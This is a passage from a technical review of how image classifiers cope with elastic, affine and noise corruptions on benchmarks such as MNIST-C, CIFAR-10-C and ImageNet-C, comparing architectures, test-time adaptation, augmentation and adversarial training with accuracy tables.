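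Benchmark distortions are usually rougher as well. At level 5 of CIFAR-10-C, elastic_transform moves the content about as far as the one-pixel deformations of Petrini and colleagues, but its elastic field is about four times as steep as theirs at the cut-off *c* = 3. They found similar correlations between *R* and test error for other cut-offs and displacements, but they always measured that error on undistorted images. A network with a low *R* is likely to do well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C has to be measured separately.

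## Accuracy on fixed sets of distorted images

MNIST-C gives separate scores for shear, scale, rotation and translation, so it is a good place to compare distortion with noise. Mu and Gilmer tested six networks on it, including four that work in quite different ways:

- The plain network is an ordinary convolutional network, trained on clean MNIST digits.
- The PGD-trained network is a convolutional network with adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm called projected gradient descent looked for a small change in pixel values that increased the network's error, and the network then trained on the altered image.
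- The capsule network groups its units into vectors. The length of a vector gives the probability that a feature is present, and its direction describes the feature's pose.
- ABS (analysis by synthesis) models how each class of digit generates images, and picks the class that best accounts for the test image.

| Accuracy, per cent | Plain | PGD-trained | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.22 | 98.40 | 99.39 | 98.99 |
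| Shear | 97.68 | 97.02 | 98.37 | 97.50 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.93 | 96.26 | 86.19 |
| Rotation | 93.73 | 91.51 | 93.51 | 91.66 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 53.75 | 63.73 | 50.24 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.27 | 97.34 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 57.47 | 85.45 | 97.10 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 19.67 | 98.08 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 91.21 | 80.06 | 77.60 | 82.46 |

Shear lowers the plain network's accuracy by less than two percentage points and rotation by five and a half, but translation lowers it by 43. A third of the network's errors on MNIST-C are on translated digits. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, but small convolutional networks usually end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position. The training digits are all in the centre, so training does little to fit those weights to digits elsewhere in the image.

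### Noise and movement as separate abilities

Robustness does not appear to be a single ability, since a network that does badly on noise may do much better on movement. The PGD-trained network makes nearly nine times as many errors as the plain one on impulse noise, but only a third more on rotation and 6 per cent more on translation. ABS is the most accurate of the six networks on impulse noise and the least accurate on translation. The capsule network is the most accurate on shear, scale and translation, but has the lowest average on the benchmark because it fails on brightness, fog and stripes. Across the six networks, the correlation between accuracy on impulse noise and accuracy on translation is −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero for so few networks.

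Robustness to noise also depends on the type of noise, since the PGD-trained network handles shot noise about as well as the plain one. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found adversarial training on MNIST teaches a network to threshold pixel values at around half of full brightness. Nearly all clean MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold removes small changes. It can't remove impulse noise, which turns black pixels white and white pixels black, and a general increase in brightness can lift the background over the threshold. A threshold also doesn't correct changes in position, which is consistent with the small changes in accuracy on shear, rotation and translation. It doesn't obviously explain the fall to 85.93 per cent on scaled digits.

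The PGD-trained network also has a different architecture from the plain one, and Mu and Gilmer give no scores for the same architecture with ordinary training. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the architecture rather than adversarial training.

A more recent comparison also found that noise and movement affect accuracy differently. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) compared two ways of combining three small networks on MNIST. One method, CDEC, uses networks that output an amount of evidence for each class, while the other is Bayesian and averages over many possible network weights. CDEC was slightly more accurate on clean digits (98.11 against 97.50 per cent) and was also ahead on translated and partly covered ones. But with added Gaussian noise, at a standard deviation of a fifth of the full brightness range,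 CDEC fell to 47.92 per cent while the Bayesian method scored 90.30. CDEC's uncertainty scores still distinguished corrupted images from clean ones well, so a method can detect that an image is corrupted without being able to classify it.

### Capsule networks and affNIST

Capsule networks should suit affine distortions because they represent a feature's pose separately from its presence. The best-known evidence comes from Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton at Google Brain. In 2017 they trained a capsule network and a conventional convolutional network on MNIST digits at random positions in a larger black frame, then tested both on affNIST, a set of MNIST digits with small random affine distortions. Both networks scored 99.2 per cent on digits that were only shifted, but on affNIST the capsule network scored 79 per cent and the conventional one 66 per cent.

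Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017), in *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, trained a capsule network and a modified AlexNet on undistorted images from four datasets. They then tested both networks on images with a random rotation of up to 20 degrees, a random shear of up to 0.2 along each axis, a random shift of up to 1 along each axis (presumably in pixels) and a fixed scaling to 150 per cent.

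| Accuracy, per cent | Capsule, normal | Capsule, distorted | AlexNet, normal | AlexNet, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50 | 42.75 | 98.47 | 55.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.80 | 30.01 | 83.00 | 25.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.53 | 22.89 | 49.97 | 20.21 |
| SVHN | 91.06 | 24.24 | 87.43 | 22.86 |

On distorted images, the capsule network was less accurate than AlexNet on MNIST and one to four percentage points more accurate on the other three datasets. Nair and colleagues also compared the drop in accuracy from normal to distorted images, which was larger for the capsule network on all four. However, a network that is less accurate on normal images has less accuracy to lose. Guessing gives about 10 per cent, so a fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above 10 per cent that remains after distortion. By this measure, the capsule network did better on Fashion-MNIST (25 against 22 per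 cent) and marginally better on SVHN, but worse on MNIST (37 against 51) and CIFAR-10 (22 against 26).

The scaling probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. If 150 per cent means enlargement, ink 10 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 5 pixels in every test image, whereas the largest rotation moves it by only 3.5 pixels and the largest shear by 2. A digit 20 pixels tall grows to 30 and no longer fits in the 28-pixel frame. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, only the central 44 per cent of each image remains. The test therefore measures tolerance of close-ups and cropping as much as tolerance of small affine distortions.

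Nair and colleagues later warned that the capsule code they built on deviates from the original design, and they had not tuned either network for the four datasets. Their result is therefore weak evidence against capsule networks in general, but it shows that the advantage on affNIST doesn't always carry over to other tests. On the four affine corruptions of MNIST-C, the capsule network averages 88.0 per cent and the plain network 85.9. On digits, then, capsule networks lead by 13 points in one test and 2 in another, and trail by 12 in a third. Differences in training may explain some of this variation, because Hinton's group trained on shifted digits, whereas Nair and colleagues used the ordinary training images.

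### Shifts and rotations outside the training range

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) measured accuracy at each step of rotation or shift, which shows where it starts to fall. This can't be seen from a single score for an affine test set. They coloured MNIST digits blue, put them on random black-and-white checkerboards and either rotated them in steps of 36 degrees or shifted them in steps of 2 pixels. Any part of a digit that left the frame on one side came back on the other. They left out the 9s because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The training images covered rotations of up to 72 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction.

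Dinh and Deny's baseline network scored between 74 and 79 per cent on rotations in the training range and between 25 and 32 per cent on all larger ones. For shifts, the drop in accuracy depended on the direction. A vertical shift of 8 pixels cut accuracy from 83 per cent to between 21 and 23, while a horizontal shift of the same size cut it from 89 per cent to about 60. Dinh and Deny don't explain the difference. A test set with shifts in only one direction could therefore give a misleading picture of how well a network handles translation.

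Their alternative adds an operator, a matrix that represents one step of rotation or translation inside the network. The network turns the image into a list of 70 numbers. During training, it receives the number of steps by which the digit has turned or moved and applies the matrix that many times in reverse, which should give the list for an upright, centred digit. Two differently transformed copies of one digit must then produce nearly the same list. At test time the number of steps is unknown, so the program tries every possibility and keeps the one whose result is closest to a stored reference digit. A rotation of 180 degrees never occurs in training, but the operator can represent it as five steps of 36 degrees.

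| Accuracy outside the training range, per cent | Baseline | Fixed operator | Learned operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 25–32 | 86–87 | 86–87 |
| Horizontal shift | 28–80 | 90–94 | 72–93 |
| Vertical shift | 14–51 | 94 | 91–93 |

The researchers specified the fixed operator's matrix in advance, while the learned operator comes from the data. The method can classify a digit correctly even when it finds the wrong angle. With 2,000 reference digits, it identified the rotation in 72 per cent of cases but classified 87 per cent of the digits correctly. However, the baseline turns the image into its 70 numbers with a single linear layer and has no convolutions, so its sharp loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much a modern network would lose. Dinh and Deny also note that nobody has shown such operators to work on large, complex datasets.

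An equivariant network is built so that its internal features turn predictably when the image turns. *RECON* (2025) reports 94.59 per cent accuracy for such a network, trained on upright MNIST digits and tested on rotated ones. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the network's settings by accuracy on the test set, but the gap between this network and ordinary networks tested outside their training range is too large for that choice to explain.

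Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, tested translation, rotation and scaling on MNIST alongside noise, blur and occlusion. Their network classifies a test image by picking the training image that best matches it and using that training image's class. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct match with another image of the same class. With a moderate amount of replacement, the network was more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network on translated, blurred and partly covered digits. They don't name rotation or scaling among the distortions that benefited, so a method that helps with one affine distortion may not help with the others.

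### Slow progress on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported corruption errors (CE, with AlexNet at 100) on ImageNet-C for a series of convolutional networks.

| Network | Clean error, per cent | mCE | CE, elastic_transform | CE, glass blur | CE, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 97 | 98 | 89 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 94 | 94 | 82 |
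| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 85 | 89 | 80 |

Going from 11 to 19 layers in the VGG family reduced the corruption error (CE) on Gaussian noise by 8 but left the CE on elastic_transform at 97. ResNet-50 had a CE of 85 on elastic_transform, compared with a mean of 76.7, and only its CE on glass blur was higher. Glass blur imitates frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels, so it also moves pixel values, but much more roughly. ResNet-50 therefore improved least over AlexNet, relative to AlexNet's errors, on the two corruptions that displace pixels.

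Part of this may reflect images that no network could recognise. If distortion had made 20 per cent of the elastic_transform images unrecognisable, avoidable errors would account for 44.6 points of AlexNet's 64.6 per cent error and about 35 points of ResNet-50's error of about 55 per cent. On avoidable errors alone, ResNet-50's CE would be 78 instead of 85. Other corruptions also destroy information, so this calculation shows only that an unknown share of unrecognisable images can make progress look slower than it was.

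The lag reappears with a later network. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares AlexNet with a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels by a method called DINO. On elastic distortion, AlexNet scores 38.0 per cent and the DINO network 52.9. This 15-point gap is the smallest among ten types of corruption, compared with 18 points for brightness, 26 for motion blur and 44 for contrast. AlexNet's score on elastic distortion leaves less room for improvement than its 8.4 per cent on contrast. But AlexNet scores even higher on brightness, and the DINO network still gains more there.

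### Noise, blur or neither

Recent results allow elastic_transform to be compared with other corruptions on newer models. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, published accuracies for each corruption on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to 32-pixel images from 100 classes. They tested both CLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on the clean version of each dataset. CLIP is a large model that learned from pairs of images and texts and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the full set of CLIP scores for ImageNet-C.

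The table averages the scores for the three noises (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and the four blurs (defocus, glass, motion and zoom).

| Accuracy, per cent | Noises | Blurs | elastic_transform | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-Tiny | 54.3 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 57.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, CLIP | 44.7 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 61.2 |
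| CIFAR-100-C, CLIP | 22.1 | 38.5 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-C, CLIP | 13.7 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 25.7 |

For the transformers trained on each dataset, accuracy on elastic_transform stays within about three points of accuracy on blur, even though blur is easier than noise on the CIFAR benchmarks and harder than noise on ImageNet-C. For CLIP, elastic_transform falls about midway between noise and blur on the CIFAR benchmarks and is as hard as noise on ImageNet-C. Its difficulty relative to the other corruptions therefore varies, but for models trained on the dataset being tested, blur accuracy predicts elastic_transform accuracy better than noise accuracy does.

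The average for the blurs combines very different scores. On CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 scores 73 to 75 per cent on defocus, motion and zoom blur but only 47.5 per cent on glass blur. It scores 64.5 per cent on elastic_transform. The gap between elastic_transform and glass blur would make sense if rougher distortions reduce accuracy more, because glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels while an elastic distortion keeps most of them in order.

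*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sorts the corruptions into easy, medium and hard by the accuracy of an unadapted model. On both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, elastic_transform and motion blur are easy, glass blur is medium, and Gaussian and shot noise are hard. Impulse noise is hard on CIFAR-10-C but easy on CIFAR-100-C, which suggests that these rankings depend substantially on the model.

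The results also depend on the severity level. The CIFAR-100-C scores are for level 5. If CIFAR-100-C uses the same settings as CIFAR-10-C, the content moves less at this level than at any other. The good result for elastic_transform may therefore show only that the transformer tolerates somewhat rough shifts of less than a pixel. It doesn't show whether the transformer tolerates the larger, almost purely affine movements at levels 1 and 2.

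The elastic_transform corruption is closer to an affine distortion on Tiny ImageNet-C than on CIFAR images, but neither Sabour and colleagues nor *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* covers Tiny ImageNet-C.

### Adapting a model at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to distorted test images without using their labels. The simplest form recalculates the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its activations. TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts the scale and shift of the normalised values to make the model's predictions more confident.

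These methods help more with noise than with most other corruptions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* applies three of them to WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10-C. The average gain was 26 to 28 points on noise, 14 to 15 on blur, and 7 to 8 on the "digital" group, which consists of elastic_transform, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The group average doesn't show how much elastic_transform contributed. One likely reason for the larger gain on noise is that the unadapted network had more room to improve there. Another is that noise changes the averages and variances of the activations, while a displacement leaves pixel values largely as they were.

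Adaptation made the network less accurate in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. All of these were mild levels of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, so no method reduced accuracy at any of the five levels of elastic_transform.

Newer methods adjust the features inside the network. PEA shifts the features in successive layers towards the statistics of undistorted images. Sabour and colleagues' own method, Drift-TTA, adds small modules to a frozen network and trains them to bring the features of a corrupted image closer to those of its clean original, layer by layer. They tested each type of corruption with modules trained on the other 14, so the modules tested on elastic_transform were trained without elastically distorted images. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with the version of Drift-TTA that uses clean training images.

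| Accuracy, per cent | No adaptation | TENT | PEA | Drift-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, elastic_transform | 64.5 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Gaussian noise | 42.0 | 42.6 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-C, elastic_transform | 46.0 | 49.8 | 69.9 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 56.7 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 61.9 |

On ImageNet-C, PEA raises accuracy by 24 points on elastic_transform and one point on Gaussian noise, whereas Drift-TTA raises it by two points on elastic_transform and five on noise. Different methods therefore work better for noise and distortion, which also exposed different weaknesses on MNIST-C. This difference is less clear on CIFAR-100-C, where both methods improve accuracy on both corruptions.

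PEA's result also shows that at least about 70 per cent of the distorted photographs still contain enough information to identify the object, because an adapted network could not get 69.9 per cent of them right by chance among 1,000 classes. Lost information may still explain most of the difference between 46 per cent and a perfect score, but it clearly does not explain 24 points of it.

CLIP gains the most from methods that change how it processes the image. On the elastic_transform images of CIFAR-10-C, it scores 53.8 per cent without adaptation. Five methods that adjust only its text prompts, class descriptions or memory of earlier images score between 51.5 and 62.8. Two that adjust normalisation layers inside the model score 67.5 and 69.1, and the two versions of Drift-TTA score 74.2 and 75.4. The methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-100-C, but accuracy is lower, rising from 29.2 per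 cent without adaptation to 43.7 with Drift-TTA. On ImageNet-C, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* adapts class prototypes and not the image encoder, and raises CLIP's accuracy on elastic_transform only from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent.

Small differences between methods should be treated with caution, because Sabour and colleagues ran each experiment once and used only 2,000 images for the CIFAR tests of the version that trains on clean images. At 75 per cent accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The gain from 64.5 to 75.6 per cent is far outside this margin, but many of the smaller gaps are not.

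### One draw, two distortions, many differences

Each image in these benchmarks has one random distortion per severity level. A score of 83 per cent could mean that the network has an 83 per cent chance of classifying any image correctly under a new distortion, or that it classifies 83 per cent of the images correctly under every distortion and the rest under none. Testing ten distortions per image would distinguish these cases, because the network would classify about 16 per cent of the images correctly under all ten in the first case and 83 per cent in the second.

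Fixed files give every model the same distortions. Kayyam and colleagues used different test sets for different settings of their method, and the accuracy of the ordinary network they compared it with varied between settings, even though the settings did not affect that network. When two methods have similar accuracy, this variation could change which one scores higher.

Because elastic_transform combines affine and elastic distortion, their effects are harder to separate. The plain network on MNIST-C scores 97.68 per cent under shear and 56.33 per cent under translation, so its score on a mixture would depend mainly on how much translation the mixture contained. Researchers could separate the effects by making four versions of each test image with the same random numbers: undistorted, affine only, elastic only, and both. If the two distortions together reduced accuracy by more than the sum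 of their separate reductions, they would be making each other's effects worse.

AlexNet and the DINO network differ in architecture and training method, and CLIP differs from the other transformers in its training data and in how it assigns classes. Any of these differences could cause a gap in accuracy on distorted images, so even a clear gap would not show why one model does better than another. The adaptation results are closer to a controlled experiment because the starting network and the type of distortion stay the same while the adjustment changes. They show that adjusting internal features can recover much of the lost accuracy, but not which part of the original training left the network vulnerable.

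## What training experiments show

Training experiments can show where a network's tolerance of distortion comes from, because researchers can change the training images while keeping the network and the test fixed. The best-known early experiment, by Simard and colleagues, used distorted images for training but not for testing. They trained two kinds of network on 50,000 MNIST digits, tuned them on the remaining 10,000 training digits and counted their errors on the ordinary test set.

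| Training images | Two-layer network, error | Convolutional network, error |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 1.6% | not reported |
| With affine distortion | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| With elastic distortion | 0.7% | 0.4% |

On 10,000 test digits, changing from affine to elastic distortion reduced the errors from 110 to 70 for the two-layer network and from 60 to 40 for the convolutional one. The convolutional network's improvement is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce if the two sets of errors were independent. The choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimises) mattered about as much. With elastic distortion and a different loss function, the two-layer network made 90 errors instead of 70.

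Simard and colleagues concluded that MNIST is too small for most learning methods to learn which variations in handwriting don't matter. Distorted copies of the training images provide that information, but they didn't make up for a lack of convolutional layers. The two-layer network trained on elastic distortions still made more errors than the convolutional network trained on affine distortions.

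Elastic distortion has since become common in training for medical image analysis, where it imitates differences in anatomy between patients. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) notes that the technique remains rare in other segmentation tasks, such as labelling street scenes.

### Transfer from one distortion to another

Mu and Gilmer tested on distorted digits. They took a plain convolutional network trained on clean MNIST digits and continued its training on the corruption it would be tested on, on all 31 corruptions they had programmed, or on all but the tested one.

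| Accuracy, per cent | Clean digits only | The tested corruption | All 31 corruptions | The 30 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.33 | 99.07 | 96.88 | 87.39 |
| Rotation | 93.73 | 99.13 | 97.39 | 94.33 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 99.39 | 97.54 | 85.40 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 99.26 | 98.16 | 96.87 |

Training on the tested distortion raises accuracy to about 99 per cent in all four cases, which is as good as on clean digits. The network can therefore handle each distortion, and its accuracy was lower before because it lacked training examples.

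The 30 other corruptions were a poor substitute, even though they always included the other three affine distortions and elastic_transform. Accuracy on rotated digits hardly changed. Errors on scaled digits more than tripled, from 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. Only translation improved substantially, and it accounts for the whole average gain. Over the 15 corruptions of MNIST-C, mean accuracy rises from 90.7 to 92.2 per cent, but without translation it falls from 93.1 to 92.5. (Mu and Gilmer's own averages are slightly higher because they include the clean digits.)

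The result for rotation is surprising because shear and rotation are closely related. A small shear of strength *k* is the same as a rotation by *k*/2 radians combined with a stretch along one diagonal and a squeeze along the other. Training on sheared digits therefore includes small rotations, but always together with a change of shape. This apparently did little to make the network robust to rotation alone.

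Mu and Gilmer don't explain why translation was the exception. One possible reason is that several of the other distortions move ink into parts of the frame that are empty in clean digits, so the network learns to use those positions. The loss on scaled digits is harder to explain, but it may have little to do with geometry, since accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe also fell, from 91.47 to 75.36 per cent. Training on one affine distortion doesn't necessarily help with another.

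### Similarity between training and test distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a way to predict when training on one alteration helps with another. Their subject was augmentation, the practice of adding randomly altered copies of images to the training set. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and used its last hidden layer to turn each image *x* into a list of features *h*(*x*). They then described an alteration *t* by the average change it makes to these features:

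$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Two alterations are similar if their lists *f* lie close together, even if they work by quite different procedures.

Augmentation usually draws from a wide range of alterations, and the average of that range may not matter much. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero, so a few similar examples were enough. Their measure, the Minimal Sample Distance, therefore uses only the closest of many random draws *a* from an augmentation scheme:

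$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where the average runs over random draws *c* of the corruption. Suppose there are only two features, the corruption lies at (3, 4), and a scheme produces alterations at (3, 3) and (−3, −3). The average of the scheme is (0, 0), which is 5 away from the corruption, but the Minimal Sample Distance is 1.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of five geometric operations, including rotation, shear and translation, and four colour operations. They then measured the distance between each network's training images and the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, so networks trained on more similar images tended to make fewer errors. This relationship holds for elastic_transform but not for brightness.

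Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted, sheared or rotated images did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although no training image had motion blur. Overlaying two slightly displaced copies of a picture produces a similar blurred look.

In CIFAR-10-C, a random affine map produces nearly all the movement at the two lowest severity levels of elastic_transform, so training with random rotation, shear and translation covers much of the distortion at those levels. Researchers who exclude the test corruptions from training usually still allow these operations, because CIFAR-10-C does not list any of them as a separate corruption.

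To test how far the benefit extends, Mintun and colleagues built new benchmarks from corruptions that were far from the existing ones in their feature space. An ordinary network had nearly the same error on the old and new CIFAR-10 sets, 27.0 and 27.1 per cent. A network trained with AugMix, the augmentation method of Hendrycks and colleagues, had an error of 11.1 per cent on the old set and 16.0 per cent on the new one. Its advantage over the ordinary network was smaller on the new set but still large.

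The new set includes two smooth warps, "ripple" and "pinch and twirl". AugMix reduced the error on ripple from 21.6 to 12.1 per cent and on pinch and twirl from 11.3 to 8.3 per cent. AutoAugment, a learned set of operations that also includes geometric ones, slightly increased the error on ripple, to 23.5 per cent. Training with geometric operations can help with unfamiliar warps, but it doesn't always.

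### AugMix and PRIME on elastic_transform

AugMix applies several short chains of simple operations to copies of an image and blends the results. This adds variety, because networks tend to memorise fixed alterations according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and it avoids the damage that a single long chain would soon do to the image. The loss function also penalises the network for giving different predictions for different versions of the same image.

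*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) kept the blending but replaced the operations with three families of random transformations: filters, colour changes and smooth deformations. The deformations are the sine-wave fields that Petrini and colleagues used to measure relative stability, but with much finer waves. *PRIME* sets the frequency cut-off at 100 for CIFAR images and 500 for ImageNet, whereas Petrini and colleagues used 3 in their main comparison of architectures.

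| Accuracy, per cent | elastic_transform: ordinary | AugMix | PRIME | All 15 corruptions: ordinary | AugMix | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 63.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100-C | 68.8 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.3 | 52.0 | 56.3 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 55.0 |

ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. The network is a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-18 on the other datasets.

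On all four datasets, both methods improve accuracy on elastic_transform, by 4.5 to 11 percentage points, but they improve average accuracy over all corruptions by more. This isn't only because ordinary networks already do relatively well on elastic_transform, since on every dataset both methods also remove a smaller share of the errors on elastic_transform than of the errors overall. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, AugMix removes 41 per cent of the errors on elastic_transform and 56 per cent of the errors overall.

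PRIME's smooth deformations give it no clear advantage over AugMix's rotations and shears. On the three smaller datasets, they score within half a point of each other on elastic_transform, a gap that could easily be due to training randomness. PRIME leads by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, where it also used a simpler loss function than AugMix. This lead is hard to interpret because the two lowest levels of ImageNet-C's elastic_transform are almost entirely affine and should suit AugMix. Separate scores for each level would show whether PRIME gains mainly at the rougher ones.

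Modas and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet-100 with only some of the three families. With smooth deformations alone, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 56.2 per cent on blurs and from 62.6 to 65.4 on the digital group, which includes elastic_transform. They attribute gains on elastic_transform to the deformations but report only group averages for this experiment. Adding deformations to the other two families raised accuracy on the digital group by 0.6 points, from 74.2 to 74.8. If accuracy on the other three corruptions in the group stayed the same, accuracy on elastic_transform rose by 2.4 points.

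The blending itself may produce some of the benefit. Modas and colleagues show that a clean image blended with deformed copies can look like zoom blur or elastic_transform. They also used a separate network's features to measure how close each method's altered images come to the test corruptions. Over 1,000 ImageNet images with 100 altered versions each, the average cosine distance to the nearest version was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME, compared with 0.0254 for the clean images. This agrees with Mintun's finding that similarity to the test images predicts success.

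Augmentation is still one of the main ways to improve corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues combined artificially generated training images with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another. They reached average accuracies of 93.54 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9 on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86 on Tiny ImageNet-C. The first two are well above the averages for AugMix and PRIME in the table. However, experiments with adversarial training show that an average can rise without any improvement on elastic_transform.

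### Training against small pixel changes

Adversarial training uses small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network, without moving anything in the image. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) varied the radius, or maximum size, of these changes and tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. Size here is the Euclidean length of the change over the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

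| Radius | elastic_transform | Gaussian noise | Fog | Brightness | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 84.4 | 47.1 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 74.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| 0.1 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 92.0 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 71.5 | 90.2 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 61.5 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 79.0 | 73.7 |

All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent. A radius of 0.05 raises accuracy on elastic_transform by 2.8 points, even though a change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each by less than a quarter of one grey level out of 255. The gain has disappeared by a radius of 0.5, a common choice in research on adversarial robustness.

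Accuracy on Gaussian noise peaks at a larger radius and gains 38 points. The average can therefore hide a loss on elastic_transform. Between ordinary training and a radius of 0.5, the average rises by almost five points while accuracy on elastic_transform falls by two. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.57 points over 19 corruptions for its version of adversarial training, but readers can't tell from that average whether accuracy on elastic_transform rose or fell.

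At large radii, the network seems to get worse at recognising images in general rather than at coping with displacement. A change in brightness hardly affects an ordinary network, so accuracy on brightness roughly indicates accuracy on easy images. With ordinary training, accuracy on elastic_transform is 8.9 points lower than on brightness. At a radius of 1 the gap is only 1.9 points, but both scores are below 80 per cent.

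It is less clear why training on tiny pixel changes should help against displacement. Kireev and colleagues note that the benefit of adversarial training extends to corruptions at least ten times larger than the training radius. Yin and colleagues found a trade-off between high and low frequencies, which may explain why the benefit is limited, since a small warp affects both.

Training on images with Gaussian noise can raise or lower accuracy on elastic distortions. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every training image, accuracy on elastic_transform fell from 84.4 to 80.2 per cent, but it rose to 86.3 per cent when they added noise of a different strength to only half the images. A network trained only on noisy images adapts to that exact strength of noise and does worse even on images with less of it.

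They also tried a method, based on the perceptual measure LPIPS, that changes the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. It scored 87.2 per cent on elastic_transform, barely more than the 86.9 per cent of pixel-based training at a radius of 0.1. AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial images separately, scored highest of the adversarial methods, at 87.9 per cent. AugMix and PRIME scored about 90 per cent with the same type of network in Modas and colleagues' tests, so training on visibly altered images seems to work better against displacement.

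### Networks with built-in tolerance

A designer can build distortions into the network instead of applying them to the training images. Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021) did this in *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness* by distorting the filters of convolutional layers. Applying a filter to a distorted image gives the same result as applying a suitably distorted filter to the original. Their layer therefore holds several distorted versions of each filter, which share trainable weights, and keeps the strongest response at every position. Each version also has a trainable multiplier, which starts at 1 for the undistorted filter and 0 for the others, so the layer begins as an ordinary convolutional layer.

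The filters are called elastic, but each distortion is an affine transformation made up of a small rotation and a change of size. This is a reasonable approximation because a smooth displacement field is nearly affine over the few pixels that a filter covers, but it leaves out shear and unequal stretching.

On CIFAR-10, Gulshad and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-152, the same network trained on elastically distorted images, and a version with elastic filters in the first layer. They chose two strengths of elastic distortion that lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 5 and 10 points.

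| Accuracy, per cent | Clean | Weaker distortion | Stronger distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.53 | 87.21 | 82.24 |
| Trained on distorted images | 92.05 | 90.89 | 88.26 |
| Elastic filters | 94.50 | 90.07 | 85.55 |

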